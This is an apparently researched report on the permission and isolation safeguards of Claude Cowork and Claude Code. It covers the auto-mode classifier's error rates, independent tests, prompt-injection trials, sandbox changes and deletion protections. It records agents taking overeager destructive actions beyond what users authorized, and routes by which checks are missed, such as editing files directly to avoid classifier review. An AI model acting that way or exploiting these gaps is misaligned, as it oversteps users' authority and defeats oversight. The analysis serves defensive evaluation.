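A second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may run, but most actions don't go through it. In the March design, Claude could read and search files, and create and edit files inside the project folder, without review. The classifier reviewed the rest, including shell commands, web requests, actions in other services and changes to files outside the project.

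Anthropic exempted edits inside the project because programmers can review them in their version history. Office workers usually don't have a version history, so the same exemption would be riskier in Cowork.

Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, so that these commands reach the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude requests. It does not receive Claude's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it also received this material.

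However, the classifier often can't tell what a command will affect. For example, `mv new.docx report.docx` would replace an existing `report.docx`, but the command doesn't show whether that file exists. Claude may have listed the folder's contents a moment earlier, but the classifier does not receive that list. Similarly, if Claude wrongly believes a folder is empty, the classifier can't tell that it contains files. By August, Anthropic had partly addressed this for programmers by giving the classifier the repository's current status before Git commands that could discard unsaved work.

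### What it blocks, and what happens next

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

The rules at launch covered more than twenty kinds of action. Anthropic's autumn documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and "irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session". In auto mode, the classifier also decides whether to allow `rm -rf ~`, the kind of command that reportedly wiped a Mac in December 2025.

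Many of these actions are fine if the user asked for them, so the classifier must also judge what the user authorized. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything Claude chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and not to treat "clean up my branches" as permission to delete a batch of them.

When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session. A separate scanner checks what Claude reads and adds a warning if the content looks like a prompt injection.

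### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' Claude Code sessions. It treated these actions as harmless, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of them. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data.

The table applies the first two rates to 10,000 harmless actions and 100 overeager ones. The real share of overeager actions is probably far smaller, but Anthropic has not published it.

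| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Overeager actions let through, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 850 | about 7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 17 |

The second stage prevents 810 needless blocks but lets through about ten more overeager actions. Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this, because with the first stage alone, a session of entirely harmless work would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions, and the prompts would return. With both stages, it would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions.

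The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Davidov's consent to deleting temporary Office files could cause this kind of error.

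### Tests by outside researchers

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse figures. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits, such as a request to clean up stored files that didn't specify which ones. The researchers compared 253 actions with a list of what each task permitted. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that their tasks did not permit.

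Part of the failure came from the exemption for edits inside the project. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier. When Claude lacked the usual command for a job, it often edited the underlying files instead, which had the same effect but received no review. Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks.

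In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the 128 tasks with a newer version. Auto mode blocked 11 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. It approved the other 13 out-of-scope actions, but when the researchers submitted the same 24 twice more, it approved 10 and then 16.

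They then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for instance that Claude could delete only files belonging to the current user. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67% to 8%, and wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. When Claude Code repeated the tasks with the limits stated, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

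Most of the original errors thus involved rules that nobody had given Claude or the classifier. The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were always correct and complete, which a user's instructions often won't be. Still, a user can probably prevent more mistakes by writing "delete only the files ending in .tmp, and leave every folder alone" than by relying on a check to infer that limit.

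A clear request does not prevent harm when a program does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. One tool is supposed to publish a project but also replaces the project's source code with a comment. With no approval step, 72% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 63% in auto mode, a difference of about nine tasks.

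The researchers ran Claude Code's own software but used other companies' models as both agent and classifier. Anthropic's models might do better, but they would still lack the same information. Wu and colleagues propose running each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, reporting what changed, and only then deciding whether to keep the result. This method reduced harm to 7% when it replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier. The researchers designed both the method and the test, but the result supports the idea, raised at Cowork's launch, of letting Claude work on a copy. Cowork's users are less exposed to hidden code when Claude writes its own scripts, because the classifier can read them.

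### Attacks that auto mode has faced

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode or other safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all of the protection, and the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

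The pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger, who had reported the weakness in claude.ai, then got attacks past auto mode in three or four of every five attempts, though he made only a handful.

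The classifier also depends on the user's messages being trustworthy. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction was in the user's own message. Auto mode is designed to treat the user's messages as authorization, so this result is expected, but it leaves someone who pastes in a stranger's prompt with little protection. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending secrets outside.

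### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Claude Code users on the Team plan. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and Anthropic released it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Users who had already chosen another default kept it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan.

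Anthropic has not published the date when auto mode became available in Cowork, and its release notes up to 6 November do not mention it. By September, Cowork had its own permission modes, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, but they appeared only for accounts where Anthropic had enabled them. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode therefore probably became available in Cowork between late March and the end of October.

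### Cowork's three settings

As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic described three settings for Cowork:

| Setting | Former name | Who reviews an action | Default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ("Manually approve") | "Ask before acting" | The user | Enterprise |
| Auto ("Automatically approve") | None given | An automated check | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team, as the rollout reaches them |
| Skip ("Skip all approvals") | "Act without asking" | Nobody | No plan |

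The defaults apply to the version that merges chat and Cowork, where the message box offers only Auto and Manual. As an exception, Enterprise users who open Cowork in Chrome's side panel do not start in Manual. Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can remove Auto. If Claude is repeatedly blocked in Auto, Cowork goes back to asking about each step.

Users can set a separate permission for each tool in a connector, such as the tool that sends email. The two settings combine as follows:

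| Permission for the tool | In Manual | In Auto | In Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |

In Auto, a tool set to "Always allow" skips the automated check, even if the user chose that setting months ago to avoid prompts. But if the connector marks the tool as destructive, as it might for one that deletes data, Cowork still runs the check or asks the user.

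When a tool is set to "Always ask", the user decides each time whether Claude can use it, and that decision replaces the automated check. Claude might still obtain the same information through a different tool without asking. Anthropic was introducing this option gradually in November, so not every user had it.

What Auto checks in a connected folder is less clear. One of Anthropic's help pages says that Auto reviews "each action", with exceptions only for connector tools. The other page's list of what Auto checks includes connectors, plugins, browsers and "some Cowork actions like fetching websites", but not edits to local files. If Cowork exempts these edits as Claude Code does, Claude can overwrite a contract in Auto without review. By default, Cowork still asks the user before permanently deleting files.

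### Whether a person would have noticed

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people approve nearly everything, so removing their approval loses little. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports this. Auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked only 143. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

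Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic also benefits when Claude works without interruption. It reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

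Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He doubted that any version could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions for Claude to run a second, malicious package as a routine step before testing.

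The experiment's more important limit for Cowork is that its commands were clearly dangerous. In Ji and Yang's tests, the danger depended on facts that the user would know and the classifier did not, such as who owned a file. A lawyer who sees a prompt to replace `contract-final.docx` may remember that a client has signed that version. Auto mode removes that prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode in Claude Code also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, although a question might have settled what the user wanted.

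Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, but few people stay that careful through a long job. Anthropic's figures describe programmers' work in Claude Code, and it has published none for Cowork. Office workers are probably even worse than the testers at judging a shell command, which is a reason to check commands automatically. But they know far more than any classifier about which of their documents matter, so there is also a case for asking them about changes to those documents.

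Asking Ana to approve the edit would not have protected her spreadsheet, and nothing about the edit would have caused an automated check for dangerous actions to block it.

Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive files. It works best for short jobs with few prompts, since the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. For a job on hundreds of files, a user will probably get more protection from stating exactly what Claude may change and connecting a copy of the folder.

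## Computer use and cloud sessions: what the folder limit covers after 2026's changes

Connecting a copy of a folder protects the original only if Claude can't change files outside the connected folders. In January 2026, the virtual machine enforced that limit for every command Claude ran and every local file it edited. By November, the desktop app enforced the limit for some actions, and the limit did not apply to others.

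### The agent leaves the virtual machine

Anthropic's engineers moved Cowork's agent from the virtual machine to the user's computer so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine failed to start. The code that the agent runs stayed inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic has not published the date of the move. The engineers described it as complete in May 2026, but in June Anthropic wrote that organizations using Cowork since the research preview were still waiting for the new design.

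After the move, different software enforced the folder limit for different actions:

| Claude's action | Where it ran in January | Where it ran after the move | What kept it to connected folders after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a shell command or script | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | The virtual machine, which contained only mounted folders |
| Reading or writing a file with Claude's file tools | Virtual machine | The user's computer | The app's own permission checks |
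| Using a local extension | Virtual machine | The user's computer | Nothing in Cowork |

The file tools let Claude open or save a file without a shell command. On Ana's Mac, unlike in the virtual machine, these tools could reach her other documents, so the app has to refuse any request for a file she has not connected. If the app's check is faulty, for example because it compares a path before resolving a symbolic link, Claude could change any file that Ana can.

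The engineers write that the move had "minimal security impact" because the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. This argument is fair for shell commands, which can do the most damage in one step, but less convincing for the file tools, whose limit now depends on software Anthropic wrote itself, like the proxy that failed in January. When the virtual machine fails to start, Claude's file tools keep working, and only the app's checks restrict them.

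Local extensions are small programs that give Claude extra tools, such as access to a database on the user's computer. The engineers moved them out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some could not work inside it. They now run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so a badly written or malicious extension can change files in any folder. Anthropic advises users to install only verified extensions.

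Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that Anthropic had partly mitigated the escape from the virtual machine that researchers found in July.

### Computer use works outside the folder limit

On 23 March 2026, Anthropic gave Pro and Max subscribers an early version of computer use in both Cowork and Claude Code. Claude takes screenshots to see the screen, then clicks and types. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude uses the feature when it lacks a more precise tool, such as a connector. The user has to switch the feature on first.

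Computer use has no sandbox. The user grants permission for each application instead of each folder. Anthropic warns that Claude can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through any approved application. Deletion protection does not cover these actions.

Suppose Ana has connected only her Downloads folder, but lets Claude use Excel to adjust a chart. Excel can open any workbook on her Mac, so Claude could open one in Documents and save changes to it. If she also approves Finder, Claude could drag a folder from Documents to the Trash. She could put that folder back unless Claude also emptied the Trash. The Mac may show a confirmation dialog before emptying it, but Claude could click the button to confirm.

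Anthropic's Claude Code documentation says that Claude can look at a browser but not click in it, and can click in a terminal but not type. This should stop it from typing `rm -rf` there. Claude has full control of most other applications.

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes further safeguards. Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency applications by default, and users can add others to a blocklist. It also trains Claude to avoid risky operations, including changing or deleting files, but says Claude may sometimes do them anyway. Approving one application can affect another. For example, clicking a link in an email may open a browser the user never approved.

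On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows by default, so the user can keep using the computer but is less likely to see a wrong click. Anthropic also promoted computer use for jobs that people assign from their phones while they are away from the computer and can't see its screen.

Anthropic strongly advises against using the computer use feature for legal documents, financial accounts, medical information, or applications containing other people's personal data. A large part of office work involves such material. The simplest precaution for someone who needs Claude to stay within the folder limit is to leave computer use off.

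### Sessions move to Anthropic's servers

On 7 July 2026, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, starting with Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* presented this as a way to continue work after the user closes the laptop. Sessions then ran in the cloud by default, but users could still run them locally, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*.

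On 6 October, Anthropic removed that choice for new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Tasks that users had already started on their own computers stayed there. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* tells anyone who wants new tasks to run only on their computer to use Claude Code in the desktop app, so office workers who need this have to switch to a programmers' tool. Team and Enterprise customers can still run Cowork locally.

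Even in local sessions, the agent sent the text of the files it read to the Claude model on Anthropic's servers. In a cloud session, the agent and its code run there too, and Anthropic stores copies of the files they use.

### One spreadsheet in a cloud session

Suppose Ana starts a task on her Mac and asks Claude to correct a column in `clients.xlsx`, which is in her Downloads folder. Based on Anthropic's help page and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the file takes this route:

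1. **Anthropic creates a sandbox for the session.** It runs on Anthropic's servers and starts without any files from Ana's Mac.
2. **Claude requests the spreadsheet.** The request goes to the Claude app on Ana's Mac. If the app is closed, the session continues but can't access the file.
3. **The app checks the request.** It confirms that Ana has connected Downloads and that her permissions allow the action.
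4. **Claude fetches a copy.** It takes only the file it needs, and the rest of Downloads stays on the Mac.
5. **Claude edits the copy.** If it writes a script for the job, the script runs in the sandbox.
6. **Claude saves the result to Downloads.** The app checks this request as well, then changes the spreadsheet on Ana's disk.

Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends, but it deletes the fetched copy only after Ana deletes the session. Anthropic says it removes deleted tasks from its storage within 30 days.

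This arrangement protects Ana from some destructive commands. For example, `rm -rf ~/` would have emptied her real Downloads folder in the January design, but it deletes only copies in the cloud sandbox. Claude can still change or delete the originals through the desktop app, where deletion protection applies.

The copy doesn't protect Ana from a bad edit. If Claude sorts the names without the amounts, as in the earlier example, it will save the wrong version over the right one in step 6. Anthropic doesn't describe a separate step where Ana compares the two versions before Claude replaces hers.

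The cloud sandbox also has no access to Ana's home or office network, so an attacker who took control of Claude's code could not use it to explore other computers there. Internet traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code inside can't reconfigure. The login tokens for her connectors never enter the sandbox.

In exchange, Ana stores more of her work with Anthropic. Someone whose contract requires client files to stay on a particular computer can't use a cloud session for them. On individual plans, a privacy setting determines whether Anthropic may use the conversations to improve its models. Anthropic does not train Claude on data from Team and Enterprise customers.

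Claude can also reach connected folders while the desktop app is open, even if Ana is elsewhere. She can direct a session from her phone, and so could anyone who got into her account. Anthropic reduces this risk by giving local file access only to scheduled tasks and to sessions that began on the desktop. Ana can reduce it further by disconnecting a folder or closing the app when the job is done.

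Closing the app during a job can also leave the work unfinished. If Ana shuts her laptop while Claude is sorting 2,000 files, Claude may lose access after moving only half of them. She should check where the job stopped before she restarts it or tidies up by hand.

### Scheduled tasks run without supervision

Anthropic added scheduled tasks on 25 February 2026. A user writes an instruction once, and Claude carries it out every hour, day or week. At first the computer had to be awake with the app open, as TechRadar's *Good new for forgetful workers* reported. Since July, scheduled tasks have been able to run in the cloud with no device switched on.

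According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, choosing a local folder for a task turns on a setting called "Require this computer", and the task then runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open. Both conditions can be met when no one is in the office, so an hourly task that starts misfiling documents at 6 p.m. on Friday can repeat the mistake about 60 times before anyone arrives on Monday morning.

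The user also makes some decisions before knowing which files they will affect. An instruction to archive old drafts may be safe when written but harmful a month later, after a colleague has saved a signed contract in the same folder. The user chooses an approval mode when setting up the task, and can select "Allow for all scheduled runs" to let the task use a particular connector tool in every later run. Nobody then reviews how that tool is used given what Claude has just read.

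Tasks that do require approval may run when nobody is there to give it. If a user has set a connector tool to "Always ask", a scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens when a scheduled task needs permission to delete a file.

In its July announcement, Anthropic promised that questions would reach the user's phone and that "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." That describes Manual mode, but in Auto mode a program checks most actions in the user's place. A change to 300 files is also hard to judge on a phone.

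Anthropic advises users not to schedule tasks that involve sensitive files or actions that are hard to undo, and to review the results after each run. Yet its page on scheduled tasks lists periodically sorting and cleaning up a folder as a common use, and this can be very hard to undo. It would be safer to have Claude write a daily list of the files it would move, and move them only after someone has read the list.

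### What organizations can restrict

Organizations have more control than individual subscribers. On Enterprise plans, administrators have been able to turn Cowork on for chosen groups since 9 April 2026, when Anthropic ended the research preview. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* also announced limits on individual connector tools, so a company can let Claude read from a service but not write to it. On Team plans, Cowork is on or off for everyone.

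Administrators can decide separately whether sessions may run in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers and off for Enterprise customers. Computer use is in beta on both plans and works only after an owner turns it on.

A company can close the gap left by local extensions by disabling them on the computers it manages. A cloud session can then use only the file tools limited to connected folders. Administrators can also require approval for each sensitive action by turning off "Always allow".

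Enterprise customers can also inspect what Claude receives. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), published on 5 August, describes a feature that sends every prompt and tool response to the customer's server before it reaches Claude. The server could block a file containing Social Security numbers. But the feature checks what Claude receives, so it would not detect Claude putting a wrong figure into an ordinary spreadsheet.

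### What organizations can see

The virtual machine hides Claude's commands from endpoint security software, which many employers use to detect attacks on staff computers.

By November, Anthropic was testing a way for companies to run their security software inside the virtual machine too, for local sessions on macOS and Windows. This doesn't help with cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's computers. The company's software should still be able to record the Claude app changing a local file, but it can't record the commands in the cloud that led to the change.

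Since April, Anthropic has let Team and Enterprise customers export records of which files Claude read or modified and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action. After an accident, customers can use these records to identify which files to restore from a backup.

Enterprise customers can also retrieve transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a company's own software collect records of how employees use Claude. The API did not cover Cowork in June, but Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a beta version that returns prompts, responses and tool activity together.

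### Why Syracuse University kept Cowork off

In February 2026, Syracuse University had an Enterprise plan but kept Cowork off for all its users. It gave six reasons in Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork — Overview and Security Considerations*, and Anthropic has since answered some of them:

| Syracuse's reason in February 2026 | Does it hold in November 2026? |
|---|---|
| No coverage in audit logs or the Compliance API | Mostly no. The Compliance API covers Cowork, in beta. |
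| Conversation history stays on users' computers, outside the university's control | Partly. Administrators can retrieve the history of local sessions but can't delete it. Anthropic stores cloud sessions. |
| Users may connect folders that contain sensitive data | Yes, although the university could now see which files Claude read. |
| Planted instructions and accidental deletions | Yes, although Anthropic has added safeguards. |
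| A single switch for the whole organization | No. Enterprise administrators can choose groups. |
| Cowork is a research preview | No, but several of its features are still in beta. |

The objections Anthropic has resolved are mainly administrative. The two that remain concern what Claude might do with the files. Logs and user groups don't remove those risks, but they let a university start with a small group whose work contains no student records, which was impossible in February.

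Syracuse offered Claude Code as an alternative to Cowork and said the university's audit systems covered it. Anthropic later announced that it was adding both Claude Code and Cowork to the Compliance API, so Claude Code had probably shared at least part of the audit gap that Syracuse called its most critical concern about Cowork.

Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, dated August 2026, advises Cowork users to connect only the folders a task needs, to approve actions manually when mistakes would be hard to undo, and to check with the owner of the data where appropriate. Its statement that Cowork always asks before permanently deleting files is wrong for anyone who has turned on computer use.

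## Cowork and Claude Code compared in December 2026

Syracuse University offered Claude Code to people who could not use Cowork. An office worker who makes that switch usually lets Claude run commands directly on their own computer. The table compares the two products as Anthropic documented them on 24 November 2026.

| | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Usually on the user's computer, with an optional sandbox | On Anthropic's servers, or in a virtual machine for local sessions on Team and Enterprise plans |
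| Files Claude can change | Any file the user can change, subject to approval | Files in connected folders, plus others if computer use is on |
| Default for approvals | Auto mode on every plan | Auto on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team as the rollout reaches them, Manual on Enterprise |
| Permanent deletion | Depends on the mode, with special checks for critical locations | Asks first by default, except through computer use |
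| Rules a user can set | For single commands, files and tools | For folders and connector tools |
| What the user must understand | Commands, file paths and how rules match them | What the connected folders contain and what each connector can do |

The biggest difference is that Cowork should block edits outside the folders a user has connected, while Claude Code's working folder mostly determines which actions need approval. Suppose Ana starts Claude Code in her Downloads folder, and Claude tries to edit a contract in Documents. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for her approval. In auto mode, the classifier decides, and if she has turned off permission checks, Claude makes the edit. The working folder limits shell commands only when she turns on the sandbox. In Cowork, the desktop app should refuse the edit in all three settings until she connects Documents.

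Claude Code's handling of file reads has moved slightly closer to Cowork's. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude first uses a file tool outside the working folder in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. The user can choose to block such reads in all later sessions.

### Claude Code's six permission modes

Cowork's three settings correspond roughly to Manual, auto and bypass in Claude Code, which has three more modes. The last two columns of this table compare an ordinary deletion in the working folder with one aimed at the user's entire home directory:

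| Mode | What Claude can do without asking | `rm report.docx` | `rm -rf ~` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folder | Asks | Asks |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files there | Runs | Asks |
| Plan | Explore the project and write a plan | Asks, or the classifier decides | Asks or refuses |
| Auto | Anything the classifier or a built-in exemption allows | The classifier decides | Asks in a terminal, refuses elsewhere |
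| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or that a rule allows | Refuses unless a rule allows it | Refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Runs | Asks in a terminal, refuses elsewhere |

Besides edits, the "Accept edits" mode approves `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv` and `cp` for files in the working folder, so Claude can permanently delete a document there without a prompt or an automated check. Anthropic's September summary of the modes listed `mkdir`, `touch`, `mv` and `cp` but covered `rm` and `rmdir` only with "etc." A programmer can often recover a deleted file from Git, but an office worker who picks this mode for a folder of contracts gives up Cowork's default protection against deletion.

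Claude Code's plan mode would suit many office jobs. It normally blocks edits until the user approves a written plan, which the user can also change in a text editor. Someone tidying a folder could use it to see which files Claude intends to move before it moves any. A Cowork user can also ask for such a list, but must then rely on Claude to wait for an answer.

"Don't ask" is for automated jobs that run unattended. It refuses every action that would otherwise bring up a prompt. This is safer than skipping the prompts, but a job may stop halfway because nobody thought to allow one of its steps.

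Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are an exception to the auto mode default and start in Manual.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code users can adjust any mode with rules for particular tools and commands. An allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets Claude run a project's tests without a prompt. An ask rule such as `Bash(git push *)` makes Claude Code ask before it uploads code, even in auto mode. A deny rule blocks a command in every mode, including bypass, although a user-installed extension can override some denials.

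These rules match the command as Claude writes it. If Ana denies `rm`, Claude can still delete a file with a Python script, because the script's name doesn't match the rule. A deny rule therefore works well against a known command but can't guarantee that Claude will never delete her contracts. A read-only folder comes much closer because the restriction applies to the files themselves.

Users can also state limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude believes a condition for lifting it has been met. But Claude Code condenses old messages in long sessions, and the classifier can lose a restriction when the message that stated it is removed. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold. The same problem could affect an instruction such as "never overwrite originals" in a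 long job.

A project's own settings file cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a malicious project can't use it to switch off the prompts.

Cowork users make fewer choices than Claude Code users and have fewer chances to write a rule that allows more than they intended. But they normally can't protect one document in a connected folder while leaving the rest open. They would have to move that document out of the folder.

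### Protected paths

Claude Code treats some paths as protected because they control how the computer or Claude behaves. These include `.git`, which holds a project's history; `.claude`, which holds Claude's settings; and files such as `.bashrc`, which contains commands that run when a terminal opens.

In Manual and "accept edits" modes, Claude Code asks the user before Claude writes to one of these paths. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the write, though Claude can edit other files in the working folder without review. "Don't ask" mode blocks the write, and bypass mode allows it. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve these writes in advance.

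The list protects a programmer's tools but nothing an office worker would call a document. Claude Code treats Ana's spreadsheet of unpaid bills as an ordinary file. No fixed list could mark it as important, because another user might want to delete a file with the same name.

### Delete commands aimed at critical locations

Claude Code also checks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands that would remove a critical path. These paths include the top of the file system and the folders directly beneath it, the user's home directory, and the working folder and any folders that contain it.

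The check covers an easy mistake with shell variables. `$DIR` stands for the text a script has stored under the name `DIR`. If that text is empty, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the computer that the user has permission to delete. Claude Code therefore treats `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` as critical. Writing `"${DIR:?}"/*` instead makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty, so the command passes the check.

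Claude Code also checks for these deletions inside longer commands, such as `bash -c 'rm -rf ~'`. But Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and that other programs can delete the same locations. If the check misses a deletion, an allow rule or bypass mode can let the command run without a prompt.

In September, auto mode left critical deletions to the classifier. Since version 2.1.281, Claude Code has asked the user instead, in both auto and bypass modes. The prompt appears only in a terminal and waits two minutes. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and lets Claude continue with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further critical deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

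On Windows, Claude Code is stricter about PowerShell's `Remove-Item`, which it refuses to run in every mode if the target is the home directory or a system folder, or ends in a wildcard such as `\*`.

None of this would have protected the photos that Davidov reported losing from his wife's desktop. If Claude Code had been working on the desktop, it would not have treated a "photos" folder there as a critical path. Claude Code's check covers locations that nearly everyone would regret losing, while Cowork's deletion protection is supposed to cover any file.

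### Turning off the last deletion prompt

Since version 2.1.311, users have been able to remove the critical-path prompt from bypass mode by starting Claude Code with `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS=1`. A command such as `rm -rf ~` can then run without anyone seeing it first.

Anthropic advises using this option only in an isolated environment whose contents the user does not need to keep. It makes sense in a disposable container, where a permission prompt can interrupt an overnight job to protect files that the user will delete anyway.

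Anthropic has also made the option hard to turn on by accident. Claude Code ignores it in a settings file, shows a notice at startup when the variable is set, and does not apply it in the desktop app. A rule that blocks shell commands or requires approval for them also keeps the prompt in place.

Claude Code can't ensure that people follow the advice about isolation. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission prompts turned off, and Anthropic has not published how many of those ran in a container. Someone who uses the new option on an ordinary laptop removes a prompt that could have stopped the December 2025 accident. Anthropic describes no equivalent option for Cowork.

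### Matching isolation to the user's ability to oversee

Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine on the principle that isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the agent. Its engineers described two mistakes to avoid: "too much friction for experts, too much trust for non-experts". When they compared the products, they wrote that Claude Code's users "must interpret bash", the language of many shell commands, but marked reliance on the user as not applicable to Cowork.

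That entry overstates Cowork's protection. Cowork users don't have to read commands, but they do have to choose folders, judge connectors and decide whether to turn on computer use, and the protection depends on those choices. For example, a user who connects an entire home folder removes most of the limit on Cowork's file access.

The principle also fits Claude Code less well now that both products default to auto mode on many plans. Anthropic gave programmers weaker isolation because they could judge what Claude was about to do. In auto mode, Claude Code no longer asks them to approve most actions, and the sandbox remains optional. Programmers' ability to read a command offers little protection if it finishes before they see it.

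In May, the engineers called auto mode "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox" and said it was no substitute for a sandbox. By September, Anthropic's table of common setups listed "None" as the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode, with a sandbox or container as an additional defense. These statements are hard to reconcile. The engineers' advice to contain an agent first and steer the model's behavior second also supports turning the sandbox on by default.

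Anthropic can answer that few programmers read the prompts carefully, so auto mode replaced a weak human check with an automated one that did better in Anthropic's experiment. Programmers also often keep copies of their work on another server, and a compulsory sandbox would interfere with tasks that need the network or other parts of the computer. These are good reasons to prefer auto mode to constant prompts, but they don't explain why someone whose task fits in the sandbox should work without it.

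Cowork still follows the principle for shell commands, because its code runs in isolation whichever setting the user chooses. The automated check matters more for connectors, because sandboxing can't undo an email that Claude has sent.

By default, Enterprise customers approve actions manually in Cowork, which is aimed at office workers, and start in auto mode in Claude Code, which is aimed at programmers. Office workers may know less about shell commands than programmers do, but many of Cowork's prompts concern actions they understand, such as sending a message to a client. A lawyer may struggle to judge a `find` command but know very well whether a client should receive a draft. Manual approval suits Cowork better when the sandbox handles the commands and users make the decisions about their own work.

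### A phishing email that targeted the user

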